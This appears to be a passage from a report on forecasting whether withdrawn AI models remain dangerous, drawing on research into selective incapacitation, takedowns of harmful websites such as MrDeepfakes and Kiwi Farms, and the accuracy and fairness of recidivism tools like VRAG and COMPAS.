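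This formula assumes that criminal careers are much longer than prison stays. If they aren't, some offenders would have stopped committing crimes during their sentence anyway, and the rest of the sentence prevents none. Under Shinnar and Shinnar's exact formula, an average career of five years would lower the reduction in this example from 23% to about 18%.

The model also treats the number of criminals as fixed. If someone new takes a prisoner's place, the model overestimates how much crime prison prevents. It leaves out deterrence, as Avi-Itzhak and Shinnar acknowledge, so it could also underestimate the benefit. Both omissions are hard to correct because nobody can observe what a prisoner would have done if free, as Bhati (2007) points out in *Crimes Averted by Incapacitation*.

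### Predicting whom to lock up

Greenberg (1975), in *The Incapacitative Effect of Imprisonment*, distinguishes selective incapacitation, which confines people because they are predicted to offend, from collective incapacitation, which doesn't require such a prediction. For AI, selective incapacitation would mean withdrawing one model that tests suggest is especially dangerous, and collective incapacitation would mean restricting every hosted model of a certain kind.

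Greenwood and Abrahamse proposed selective incapacitation for robbers and burglars. They drew on a survey of about 2,100 men in prisons and jails in California, Michigan and Texas. Half of those who admitted robbery reported fewer than 5 a year, but the most active tenth reported more than 87. If courts could identify the most active robbers, they could prevent more robberies without using more cells.

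Their scale gave an offender one point for each of seven facts:

- an earlier conviction for the same type of crime
- more than half of the previous two years in custody
- a conviction before the age of 16
- time in a state or federal juvenile facility
- heroin or barbiturate use in the previous two years
- heroin or barbiturate use as a juvenile
- a job for less than half of the previous two years

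Four points or more marked someone as a high-rate offender. Among California robbers, this group reported an average of 30.9 robberies a year, compared with 2.2 for those with zero or one point. On those figures, a year in prison prevents 14 times as many robberies if the prisoner comes from the high-rate group. Greenwood and Abrahamse estimated that California could cut robberies by 15%, with 5% fewer robbers in prison, by lengthening sentences for the high-rate group and shortening them for everyone else. Lengthening sentences for all robbers would require 25% more prisoners for the same cut.

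The results were worse elsewhere. Texas would have needed to hold 30% more robbers to reduce robberies by 10%, because its prisoners reported far fewer crimes. In Michigan, burglars the scale classified as low-rate reported twice as many burglaries as those it classified as medium-rate, though the low-rate group had only 25 people.

Some state legislators introduced bills based on the idea in 1982 and 1983, before anyone had tested the scale on a new group of offenders. Visher (1986) reviews the criticisms in *The Rand Inmate Survey*. The prisoners in the survey weren't typical of the people judges sentence, and they may not have told the truth about their crimes. Most of the seven facts also came from the prisoners' own accounts, and critics expected the scale to be much less reliable with official records. Others thought it wrong to base a sentence on such facts. A more basic problem for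 forecasting was that the scale had only been shown to fit crimes already committed.

RAND later checked what some of the California prisoners did after their release. *Selective Incapacitation Revisited* (Greenwood and Turner, 1987) found that the predicted high-rate offenders averaged 1.1 arrests a year and the others 0.8. The difference was much larger in the original survey, where the high-rate robbers had reported about four times as many robberies as the rest. The prisoners may have exaggerated, or the most active robbers may also have been the best at avoiding arrest. The researchers couldn't tell, and concluded that they had neither confirmed nor refuted the original findings.

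Like arrest records, a developer's records of AI misuse include only detected cases, and skilled attackers may be the hardest to detect. If a model has few recorded misuses, that might be because most of the people misusing it are careful.

### A policy that appeared to work

A 2001 Dutch law let courts give prolific offenders prison terms about ten times longer than usual. Offenders qualified by their record, such as ten arrests and three convictions within five years, rather than by a score that included their childhood and employment. Vollaard (2013), in *Preventing crime through selective incapacitation*, compared 31 cities that applied the law differently and found that the longer sentences had reduced theft by 25%. The law had diminishing returns, as one would expect if the cities that used it most had to imprison less active thieves.

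This is better evidence than Greenwood and Abrahamse's estimate because Vollaard measured theft in whole cities after a real change in policy. If other local thieves had taken over from the prisoners, the figures would have included their thefts too. The comparison would miss thieves who moved elsewhere, and it can't easily separate the thefts that prison prevented from those deterred by the threat of a long sentence.

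It is less clear whether the policy was worth its cost. DutchNews' *Long sentences save society millions* (2010) reports Vollaard's estimate that a year in prison for a repeat offender cost €50,000 and saved €150,000 in stolen property, damage and policing. He stressed that this applied only to repeat offenders. *Selectively Incapacitating Frequent Offenders* (Blokland and Nieuwbeerta, 2007) simulated various selective policies with data on Dutch criminal careers and found that the costs of prison typically exceeded the benefits.

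### When someone else takes over

Replacement occurs when other offenders or suppliers cause the harm that a removed one would have caused. Greenwood and Abrahamse listed it as one of the assumptions to be tested, and five years later Greenwood and Turner wrote that nobody had yet shown that it happens.

Drug dealing is the usual example of replacement. When police arrest a dealer, the customers still want drugs, and their money attracts another seller. Arresting a burglar doesn't create an opening for another burglar in this way. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that after the FBI closed Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs, the trade split among several smaller markets. That suggests a high rate of replacement, though it doesn't show whether total sales fell.

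Withdrawing an AI service is more like arresting a dealer than arresting a burglar, because the people who want to misuse the service remain free to look for another. A simple estimate of the benefit therefore has to include replacement:

harm averted = rate of harm × duration of removal × (1 − share replaced)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people misuse an AI service 100 times a month and its developer takes it offline for 3 months. If 70% of the 300 misuses expected in that time move to other services, the shutdown averts 90. If 50% moved, it would avert 150, and if 90% moved, only 30. The share that moves to other services matters as much as the length of the shutdown, and is usually much harder to know.

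The share should measure harm rather than attempts. If 70% of the misusers switch to a service that helps them succeed only half as often, they replace 35% of the harm, and the shutdown averts 195 successful misuses out of 300. The share can exceed 100%. If news of the shutdown attracts new misusers and total misuse rises by a tenth, the share replaced is 110% and the formula gives −30, meaning 30 more successful misuses than without the shutdown.

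The rate of harm is also hard to estimate, because it should be the rate that would have occurred without the removal. If misuse was already growing by 20 a month, the three months might have brought 120, 140 and 160 misuses, or 420 in all. A forecaster who assumed a constant 100 a month, or 300 in all, would then mistake ordinary growth for replacement. This problem affects the most relevant study of a takedown to date.

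### Deepfake pornography after MrDeepfakes closed

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for deepfake pornography, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied what happened next on the message board 4chan and two anonymized sites, Website A and Website B. Their data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025.

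They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how much activity there would have been without the two events. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that closely matched it before the House vote, and used that average as the expected level afterwards. For example, 60% of one section's posts plus 40% of another's might have matched the deepfake section for months. If those two sections now had 1,000 and 500 posts a week, the expected level would be 800. If the deepfake section had 1,000, the estimated effect would be +200 posts a week.

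To check whether such a gap was unusual, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the affected one. The p-values below reflect how the deepfake section ranked. On 4chan, it diverged the most of 10 sections, giving a p-value of 1/10, the lowest possible with 10 sections.

| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference from expected | p-value |
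|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | New posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | New posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | New posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | New posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

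Activity was above the expected level in every series except "Celebrities", where the fall could easily be due to chance. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and found that 86.1% asked for deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as the posters' girlfriends, classmates and colleagues.

The study gives good reason to doubt that the two events suppressed deepfakes on these sites. It is much weaker evidence for Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's claim that the events caused the increases. The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. The increase on Website A also began in mid-March, before either event. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the Act, or reacted to a British deadline on 16 March for sites to assess the risk of illegal content. 4chan was offline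 from 14 to 25 April and still recovering when the House voted.

A bigger problem is that image generators improved and spread during 2025, which would have increased AI-made pornography even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. The comparison sections cover other kinds of pornography, so they can't show how much AI content would have grown anyway. Website B had only recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, which doesn't require that an image show a real person. Its "Fakes" label, for images altered to look like someone else, fits the subject better and showed no clear change.

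The increase also seems too large to come only from displacement, in which harmful activity moves to another place or service after one closes. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 134 a week if spread evenly over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained 737 a week, more than five times as many. Even if MrDeepfakes had become busier by the end, its old users probably can't account for the whole increase. Calculating the share replaced would require weekly figures from MrDeepfakes, which the study doesn't have.

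The study also provides little evidence about how well the Act works when authorities enforce it, because the data end in September 2025 and platforms didn't have to set up the Act's removal process until May 2026.

### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people online, faced a longer effort to cut off its infrastructure. In August 2022 a member sent police a false report about a Canadian transgender activist, and armed officers came to her home. She then campaigned for technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which had protected it from attacks that flood a site with traffic, withdrew its services on 3 September. Other companies followed, and the forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

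Vu and colleagues had been collecting the forum's posts for years, so they could compare activity before and after. By the end of 2022, posts and active users had both fallen by about half. The researchers defined core users as the most active 9%, who had written about 80% of the posts. About 87% of casual users had left, but about half of the core users stayed. Those who stayed soon posted almost as often as before, so most of the decline came from people leaving.

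Kiwi Farms users initially moved to the chat service Telegram, then returned when the forum did. On some days, the forum and its Telegram channels together had more messages than the forum had before the campaign. Its main rival, Lolcow Farm, showed no significant increase. Because of the publicity, web searches for Kiwi Farms briefly rose sevenfold and visits doubled. Nearly 1,500 apparent newcomers joined in, and for about two weeks their posts were considerably more toxic than those of existing members.

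A campaign that halves activity on a harassment forum has achieved something, even if it aimed to close the forum. But the reduction may not have lasted, since Vu and colleagues report that activity returned to its earlier level at some point before the forum moved mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. They had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they couldn't say whether victims were safer. If the casual users who left had mostly been reading and joking, the harm may have fallen by much less than half.

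Unlike Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, Vu and colleagues didn't estimate what activity would otherwise have been. This matters less here because the forum had been growing steadily and the drop was sudden, so it is hard to imagine that activity would have halved anyway.

### Other takedowns

Police have repeatedly closed services that sell attacks on websites for as little as $10. Vu and colleagues summarise research on the FBI's takedowns of these services, which found that the number of attacks fell significantly but the market recovered quickly. Takedowns may be worth repeating if each one reduces attacks for some weeks, but police can't expect the effect to last. Similarly, after police seized RaidForums, a site for trading stolen data, at least three successors appeared.

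Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a similar result for prostitution. In 2018, two large sites that advertised sex closed within two weeks of Congress passing laws against online sex trafficking. Zeng, Danaher and Smith found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and within months advertising had grown on foreign sites beyond the reach of US law.

Removal has worked better on some large social networks. Vu and colleagues cite studies in which bans on Reddit and Twitter made the affected users less active and less toxic. Members of r/The_Donald, a political forum that Reddit banned, posted less after they moved to their own site, but their posts were more extreme. Reddit's ban on r/deepfakes in February 2018 worked less well. The group had more than 90,000 subscribers, according to Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*,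 and many of them moved to MrDeepfakes, which launched about a week after the ban.

### What the services that recovered had in common

The owner of Kiwi Farms was free, technically capable and determined to restore it. When protection companies dropped him, he tried others and then built his own protection system. Vu and colleagues conclude that pressure on service providers is unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities can also stop the people who maintain the site. Even arrests may not be enough, since others can set up successor sites, as they did after RaidForums was shut down.

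Existing alternatives also helped activity continue. By the time MrDeepfakes closed, Websites A and B each had more deepfake posts and contributors than MrDeepfakes ever had, so users didn't have to wait for a replacement. After the prostitution laws, advertisers could use sites abroad.

The takedown's effect also depended on how much of the supply chain it left in place. Ding and colleagues divide the technology behind deepfake pornography into 11 categories, including models, apps, websites, search engines, hosting companies and payment services. Closing MrDeepfakes removed a place to share videos and get technical help, but not the models. Losing that help may have stopped some beginners, which a count of posts on other sites wouldn't show.

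The pressure on Kiwi Farms faded before its owner gave up. Twitter posts supporting the campaign fell from almost 900 a day to fewer than 100 within a few weeks, and the activist who had started the campaign announced that the forum was dead and she was moving on.

A forecaster can reasonably look for these features, but they haven't been tested as a way to make predictions. There are few cases, and researchers identified the features after seeing what happened. Researchers are also more likely to study a notorious site that returns than an obscure one that disappears, so published cases may make recovery look more common than it is.

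### How people, websites and AI models differ

Removing an AI model differs from imprisoning a person or taking down a website because a model is easy to copy and doesn't need an audience. A prisoner can't be copied. A website's files can, but its audience is harder to move, which is why Kiwi Farms lost so many casual users. The banned Civitai models that archivists saved remained useful without the site's community.

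Hosted models are in some respects easier to remove than people or websites. Prison affects only convicted offenders, and in RAND's example only 3% of crimes led to a conviction. A developer that switches off a hosted model stops everyone from using it at once, including people whose misuse it never detected. Developers also usually cooperate, at least for a time, whereas the owner of Kiwi Farms fought to get his forum back. But a developer that loses money during a shutdown may press to end it early.

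The benefit of keeping a model offline tends to shrink as alternatives improve and users find them. A stored model will be just as capable after ten years, unlike a robber who may become less inclined to rob people during ten years in prison, but by then it may add nothing to what anyone can download. In the example of the AI service with 100 misuses a month, suppose other services replace 20% of the harm in the first month, 70% in the second and 90% in the third. The shutdown averts 80 misuses in the first month, 30 in the second and 10 in the third. If the share replaced doesn't fall, a fourth month would avert at most another 10, while honest users would lose as much as they did in the first month.

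## What predicting reoffending shows about accuracy

Too few AI models have been withdrawn to show how often estimates of whether they are still dangerous turn out wrong. Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals have predicted for decades who will offend again, and researchers have followed tens of thousands of people to check the predictions. Their results give a rough idea of how accurate predictions of danger can be. They also show that the same tool can look excellent or nearly useless, depending on which measure of accuracy its supporters report.

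### How researchers build and check a score

To build a risk score, researchers start with people whose later behaviour they already know. They list facts about each person at the time of release, such as age and number of previous convictions, and work out which facts correlate with later offending. Those facts become items on a form, each worth a set number of points. Anyone later considered for release gets a score from the same form. The prediction is usually the rate at which people in the original group with similar scores reoffended.

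The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) sorts offenders into nine categories by score. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes data on 608 violent offenders, of whom 192 (31.6%) committed another violent act during a follow-up of up to ten years. The share who were violent again within five years rose steadily from 0% in the lowest category to 100% in the highest. In the fifth category it was about 35%, so a new offender in that category would get a prediction of about 35%.

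With other tools, a psychiatrist or probation officer goes through a fixed list of factors, then uses their own judgement to rate the risk as low, moderate or high. COMPAS, a commercial program that many US courts use, calculates the rating automatically. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses a defendant's answers to 137 questions, such as whether their parents have ever been to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. It gives a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

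A score nearly always fits the people it was developed on better than it fits anyone else, because some of the patterns in any group are accidental. Researchers therefore have to test it on new people and wait to see whether they reoffend. Legislators who took up selective incapacitation in the early 1980s did so before this testing was done.

### Measures of accuracy

In an invented example, a tool assesses 1,000 people, 300 of whom later offend. It flags 400 as high-risk, and 210 of those offend.

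| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people who offend that the tool had flagged | 210 ÷ 300 = 70% |
| Specificity | Share of people who don't offend that the tool had not flagged | 510 ÷ 700 = 73% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who offend | 210 ÷ 400 = 53% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged people who don't offend | 510 ÷ 600 = 85% |

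The miss rate is 100% minus the sensitivity, here 30%, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, here 27%. A judge who already knows that the tool flagged someone needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.

A tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If such a tool gives 200 people a 30% chance of reoffending, about 60 of them will reoffend.

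All the figures in the table change with the cut-off score for flagging someone. A lower cut-off catches more offenders and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen person who offends had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

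Researchers like the AUC because it doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how common offending is. For the same reason, it leaves out much of what a decision-maker needs. Suppose a forecaster gives two groups of systems a 90% and an 80% chance of remaining dangerous, when the true chances are 9% and 8%. The order is right, so the AUC is the same as it would be with the correct probabilities, but anyone who acted on the forecast probabilities would badly overreact.

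### What reviews of the instruments found

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined results for nine common tools from 73 samples, with 24,847 people in 13 countries. Over an average of about four years, 23.7% of these people offended. The review excluded the studies in which researchers first fitted the tools, because those studies might exaggerate the tools' accuracy. It counted people as flagged if a tool rated them moderate or high risk.

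The tools for predicting violence had a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 36% and a median AUC of 0.72. In the median sample, 41% of flagged people were later violent, and 91% of unflagged people were not.

The tools identified 92% of the people who went on to be violent, but they did so by flagging most of the people assessed. The median base rate of violence in these samples was 32%. Among 1,000 people at that rate, the tools would flag 294 of the 320 who went on to be violent and 435 of the 680 who didn't, for a total of 729. About 40% of the people flagged would be violent, compared with 32% if people were flagged at random.

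The tools were better at identifying people who were safe. In the same example, about 26 of the 271 unflagged people, just under 10%, would be violent. A tool like this is more useful for deciding whom to release than whom to detain. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support using such tools as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

Flags for other kinds of offence also raised the odds only moderately. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, a summary of the same review, reports that 23% of people flagged as likely to commit a sexual offence went on to do so. The median base rate was about 17%. Among people flagged by tools that predict any offence, 52% went on to offend, compared with a base rate of about 28%.

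*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. It shares an author with the first review and found much the same. For the four tools with enough good-sized independent tests, the pooled AUC for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Across all the studies, including small ones, AUCs ranged from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

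Only one of the 50 studies reported calibration. The research therefore shows fairly well how these tools rank people, but provides little evidence on whether 30% of people given a 30% risk go on to reoffend, which is what a forecaster who publishes probabilities most needs to know. Labels are no more reliable. Singh, Fazel and colleagues note in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* that studies often don't report how many "high-risk" people were later violent, and they had to ask the researchers for the missing figures. An official who calls a withdrawn model "high-risk" without giving a number would likewise leave readers unsure how likely it is to cause harm.

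### COMPAS against untrained volunteers

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people who had little or no knowledge of criminal justice. Each of the 400 participants, recruited online, read short descriptions of 50 real defendants. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and previous adult and juvenile offences. The participants predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Since 48% of the defendants were rearrested, always answering "no" would have been right 52% of the time.

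A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which used 137 facts, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). By then, courts had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for the participants and 65% for COMPAS. But they suspected that the design had helped the humans. The participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such feedback. The descriptions also contained little besides the facts that matter most.

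For violent crime alone, where the rearrest rate was 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants who got feedback were right 83% of the time, and those who didn't were right 60% of the time. The researchers had repeatedly told both groups how rare rearrest was, but the participants without feedback still predicted it far too often.

Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time, so the 89% for COMPAS is not evidence in the program's favour. Lin and colleagues therefore compared rankings as well. In one set of 1,954 people on probation, 9% later went back to prison or jail. The researchers gave participants longer descriptions of these people, with ten risk factors. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% on average for a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% of them when ranked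 by an existing scoring tool and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own statistical model.

Members of the 2018 team contested these results, according to Scientific American, but the two studies can be reconciled. People did about as well as a formula when they had a few relevant facts and quick feedback, and worse when they had more facts to weigh and no feedback. Regulators who withdraw a few AI models a year are closer to the second situation, because they often never learn what would have happened otherwise.

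### The Baxstrom patients

People who decide whom to detain rarely find out what the detainees would have done if free. A 1966 US Supreme Court ruling gave researchers an unusual chance to see. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a prison-run mental hospital after his sentence ended because state psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary one. The court ruled that the state had denied him equal protection of the law, partly because it had not given him a proper review of whether he was dangerously mentally ill. The state then moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to 18 civil hospitals for legal reasons, rather than because doctors had changed their minds about the patients.

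Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* reports what happened to a sample of 246 of the 967 patients over the next four years. About 20% had some record of assault, inside or outside hospital. Hospitals released 121 of the sample into the community. Police arrested 21 of these (17%), and courts convicted nine, mostly of minor offences. Only 26 of the 967 patients went back to a secure hospital. If the psychiatrists' judgment amounted to a prediction of violence, it was wrong about four times out of five.

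That figure is a little unfair to the psychiatrists. They never stated a probability, a period or a definition of violence, so nobody can score their predictions exactly. When the patients moved, they were 47 years old on average and had spent an average of 14 years in institutions. Some may have been dangerous when the psychiatrists first assessed them and have grown out of it. About half never left hospital during the study, so staff were still supervising them. But hospitals don't seem to have held back the violent patients, since those with a record of assault were released almost as often as the others.

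Steadman also followed 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the two years before the ruling. Of these patients, 6% had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. This suggests the psychiatrists could rank patients by danger to some extent, even though they greatly overestimated it. But the approved men were ten years older on average, so age may explain much of the difference.

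Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes a second study, which found no sign of even that much skill. Court psychiatrists in New York judged defendants who were unfit to stand trial to be either dangerous or harmless, and both groups went first to secure hospitals. Over three years, police arrested 14% of the released "dangerous" defendants (13 of 96) for a violent crime, and 16% of the released "harmless" ones (11 of 70). No difference between the groups was larger than chance could explain.

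A team in Massachusetts had reported much better results. Of the patients it recommended for release, 8% committed another serious offence, compared with about 35% of those whom courts released against its advice. Steadman objects that some of those released against advice had more time to offend, because they had been free for about a year longer than some of the recommended patients. A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI. If copies of 60% of the models withdrawn in 2024 have turned up online, but copies of only 20% of those withdrawn this year, the reason may be that people have had less time to post the recent ones.

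### When danger is rare

Age and criminal record helped identify violent patients after the Baxstrom transfers. In one analysis of 98 patients who had returned to the community, 14 later did something violent. Researchers flagged everyone who was under 50 and scored at least 5 on a 15-point scale of criminal history. This rule flagged 36 patients, including 11 of the 14 violent ones (79%), and correctly left out 59 of the other 84 (70%). But 25 of the 36 flagged patients did nothing violent. The rule was wrong about 28 patients in all, whereas predicting that nobody would be violent would have been wrong about only 14. The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, an advantage that a real forecast would lack.

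The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. Suppose regulators have restricted 1,000 systems and 50 of them remain dangerous. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 40 of the 50 dangerous systems. It also flags 190 (20%) of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 230 flagged systems, or 17%, are dangerous. Of the 770 systems that pass, 10, or 1.3%, are dangerous.

Whether 17% justifies keeping a system offline depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, restriction makes sense when the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + k). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of this ratio for criminal justice that range from 2.6 to more than 15. The threshold is about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at 15. In the Baxstrom analysis, the rule caught 11 violent patients and raised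 25 false alarms, so it beats predicting no violence if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator might reasonably use a much higher ratio for a model that helps people make pathogens than for one that produces convincing spam.

For some questions about AI, however, most systems remain dangerous, and passing results are the ones that mislead. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 systems remain dangerous, as might be true of open-weight models whose developers claim to have removed a capability by unlearning. The same test passes 40 of the 50 safe systems but also 190 of the 950 dangerous ones, so 83% of the 230 systems that pass are dangerous. Interpreting a test result therefore requires an estimate of the base rate for that type of system and that route of survival.

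### Hosted and open-weight models on one scale

Differences in base rates also cause problems when one tool is used for two groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

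Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. When base rates differ like this, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for both groups can't also have the same miss rate and the same false-alarm rate for both. The reason is a formula that holds for any tool with a yes-or-no result:

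false-alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. The formula follows from counting cases. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − miss rate) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of safe cases, 1 − p, gives the false-alarm rate. If two groups have the same PPV and miss rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates must differ.

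Suppose a regulator uses one scale for withdrawn models, both hosted and open-weight, and counts a model as dangerous if an amateur can still use its capability six months after withdrawal. Copies of open-weight models circulate freely, so a larger share of them will count as dangerous. The regulator has set the scale so that, in each group, 60% of flagged models are dangerous and 30% of dangerous models are missed. The base rates below are invented.

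| | Open-weight models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn models | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still dangerous | 500 | 100 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 350 | 70 |
| All flagged | 583 | 117 |
| Safe but flagged | 233 | 47 |
| Share of safe models flagged | 47% | 5% |

A safe open-weight model is nine times as likely to be falsely flagged as a safe hosted model. Chouldechova also works out how such a gap affects penalties. If every flag keeps a model off the market for 12 months, safe open-weight models lose an average of 5.6 months and safe hosted models lose 0.6. The difference is the length of the penalty multiplied by the difference between the false-alarm rates.

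The regulator could instead set a separate cut-off for each group so that the error rates match, for instance with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20% in both. But about 78% of flagged open-weight models would then be dangerous, compared with 28% of flagged hosted ones. An official who treated every flagged model as dangerous would be wrong about most of the hosted ones.

The unequal error rates are less troubling here than in a court, because developers choose to publish weights, and publishing them is one reason the capability survives. Defendants don't choose their race, and race doesn't cause crime. A regulator therefore has good reason to use the type of release as evidence. But developers of safe open-weight models, many of them small, would still bear most of the false alarms. A regulator could reduce that burden without hiding it by publishing results separately for each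 type of release, with the base rate, and by requiring a second, more expensive test before anyone acts on a flag where false alarms are common.

### What the records leave out

Most studies of reoffending measure arrests or convictions. In 47 of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, the outcome was a recorded offence. The other three used reports of violent behaviour from patients or people who knew them. In the Baxstrom analysis of 98 patients, police arrested seven of the 14 violent patients and the other seven went back to hospital, so arrest records alone would have missed half of the violent patients. They would also have included people whose offences were drunkenness or vagrancy.

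The gaps are worse if they fall on one group more than another. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests than people elsewhere who behave the same way. A tool fitted to arrest records will rate those residents as riskier. Checking the tool against later arrests won't reveal the mistake, because the later records have the same bias. The difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% in the COMPAS data may partly reflect this bias.

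AI incident records probably undercount misuse of open-weight models, because a developer can log requests to a hosted model but nobody else sees what people ask a model they run on their own computers. A score based on recorded incidents could therefore rate hosted models as more dangerous only because more people are watching them. A developer that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds would also get a worse score than one that doesn't look.

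If psychiatrists keep a harmless patient locked up, the patient never gets the chance to prove them wrong. Steadman points out that this hides most false alarms and makes overprediction look like success. *Right Not To Be a False Positive* (Steadman, 1980) adds that most of the evidence on accuracy comes from patients released against psychiatric advice. These patients may be unusual, because a judge who overrules a psychiatrist has often seen some reason to think the patient safe. The Baxstrom ruling largely avoided this problem by moving nearly a thousand patients at once.

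A regulator who keeps every suspicious hosted model offline will run into the same difficulty. If nobody misuses the models, the regulator can claim to have prevented harm, and the developers can claim there was never any danger. But evaluators can still test what a withdrawn model can do, which has no equivalent for a detained patient, so only what people would have done with it remains unknown. If a court ruling or policy change lifted many restrictions at once, for reasons unrelated to the individual models, forecasters would have something like the Baxstrom data.

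### From a group's rate to a single case

Even a well-calibrated tool gives only the rate for a group, and some critics have argued that a court can learn almost nothing about one person from that rate. Hart, Michie and Cooke made this argument in 2007 using VRAG data. For the fifth of the VRAG's nine categories, they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group's risk and 3% to 91% for the risk of an individual in that group. They concluded that such wide margins made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

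Imrey and Dawid reject this as a statistical mistake. Hart and his co-authors had used a standard formula for estimating a proportion from a sample. Putting the observed rate of 35% into that formula with a sample size of one reproduces their interval of 3% to 91%. But a single person can't have an observed rate of 35%, since they either commit another violent act or don't. The calculation shows how little one could learn about a group by watching one member, whereas the VRAG rate came from everyone in the category. If the argument were sound, it would also rule out the predictions that doctors and insurers make every day.

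A group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks. If a category has a 35% rate of violence, each person in it might have a 35% chance of being violent, or 35 in every hundred might be certain to be violent and the other 65 certain not to be. A court that knows only the category should use 35% in both cases, but in the second it would gain a great deal by learning more about each person. The Baxstrom patients who went back to secure hospitals had an average criminal history score of 9.2, compared with 6.0 for all the men, but more than 90% of the patients who scored 9 or above never went back. Steadman therefore considered the score very little help with individuals.

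An AI forecast can also sensibly start with the group's rate, but forecasters have less excuse for stopping there, because a search for copies of the particular model might answer the question in an afternoon.

### Which limits carry over to AI

The main advantage of forecasting danger from AI systems rather than people is that evaluators can attack a model a hundred times without hurting anyone, whereas psychiatrists can't provoke a patient to see whether the patient becomes violent. Repeated tests can greatly reduce false alarms. In the example with 50 dangerous systems among 1,000, suppose the evaluator gives the 230 flagged systems a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first. It flags 32 of the 40 dangerous systems and 38 of the 190 safe ones, so the share that is dangerous rises from 17% to 46%. This works only if the tests fail for different reasons. If both use the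 same multiple-choice questions, a model that is merely good at guessing will get misleading results on both.

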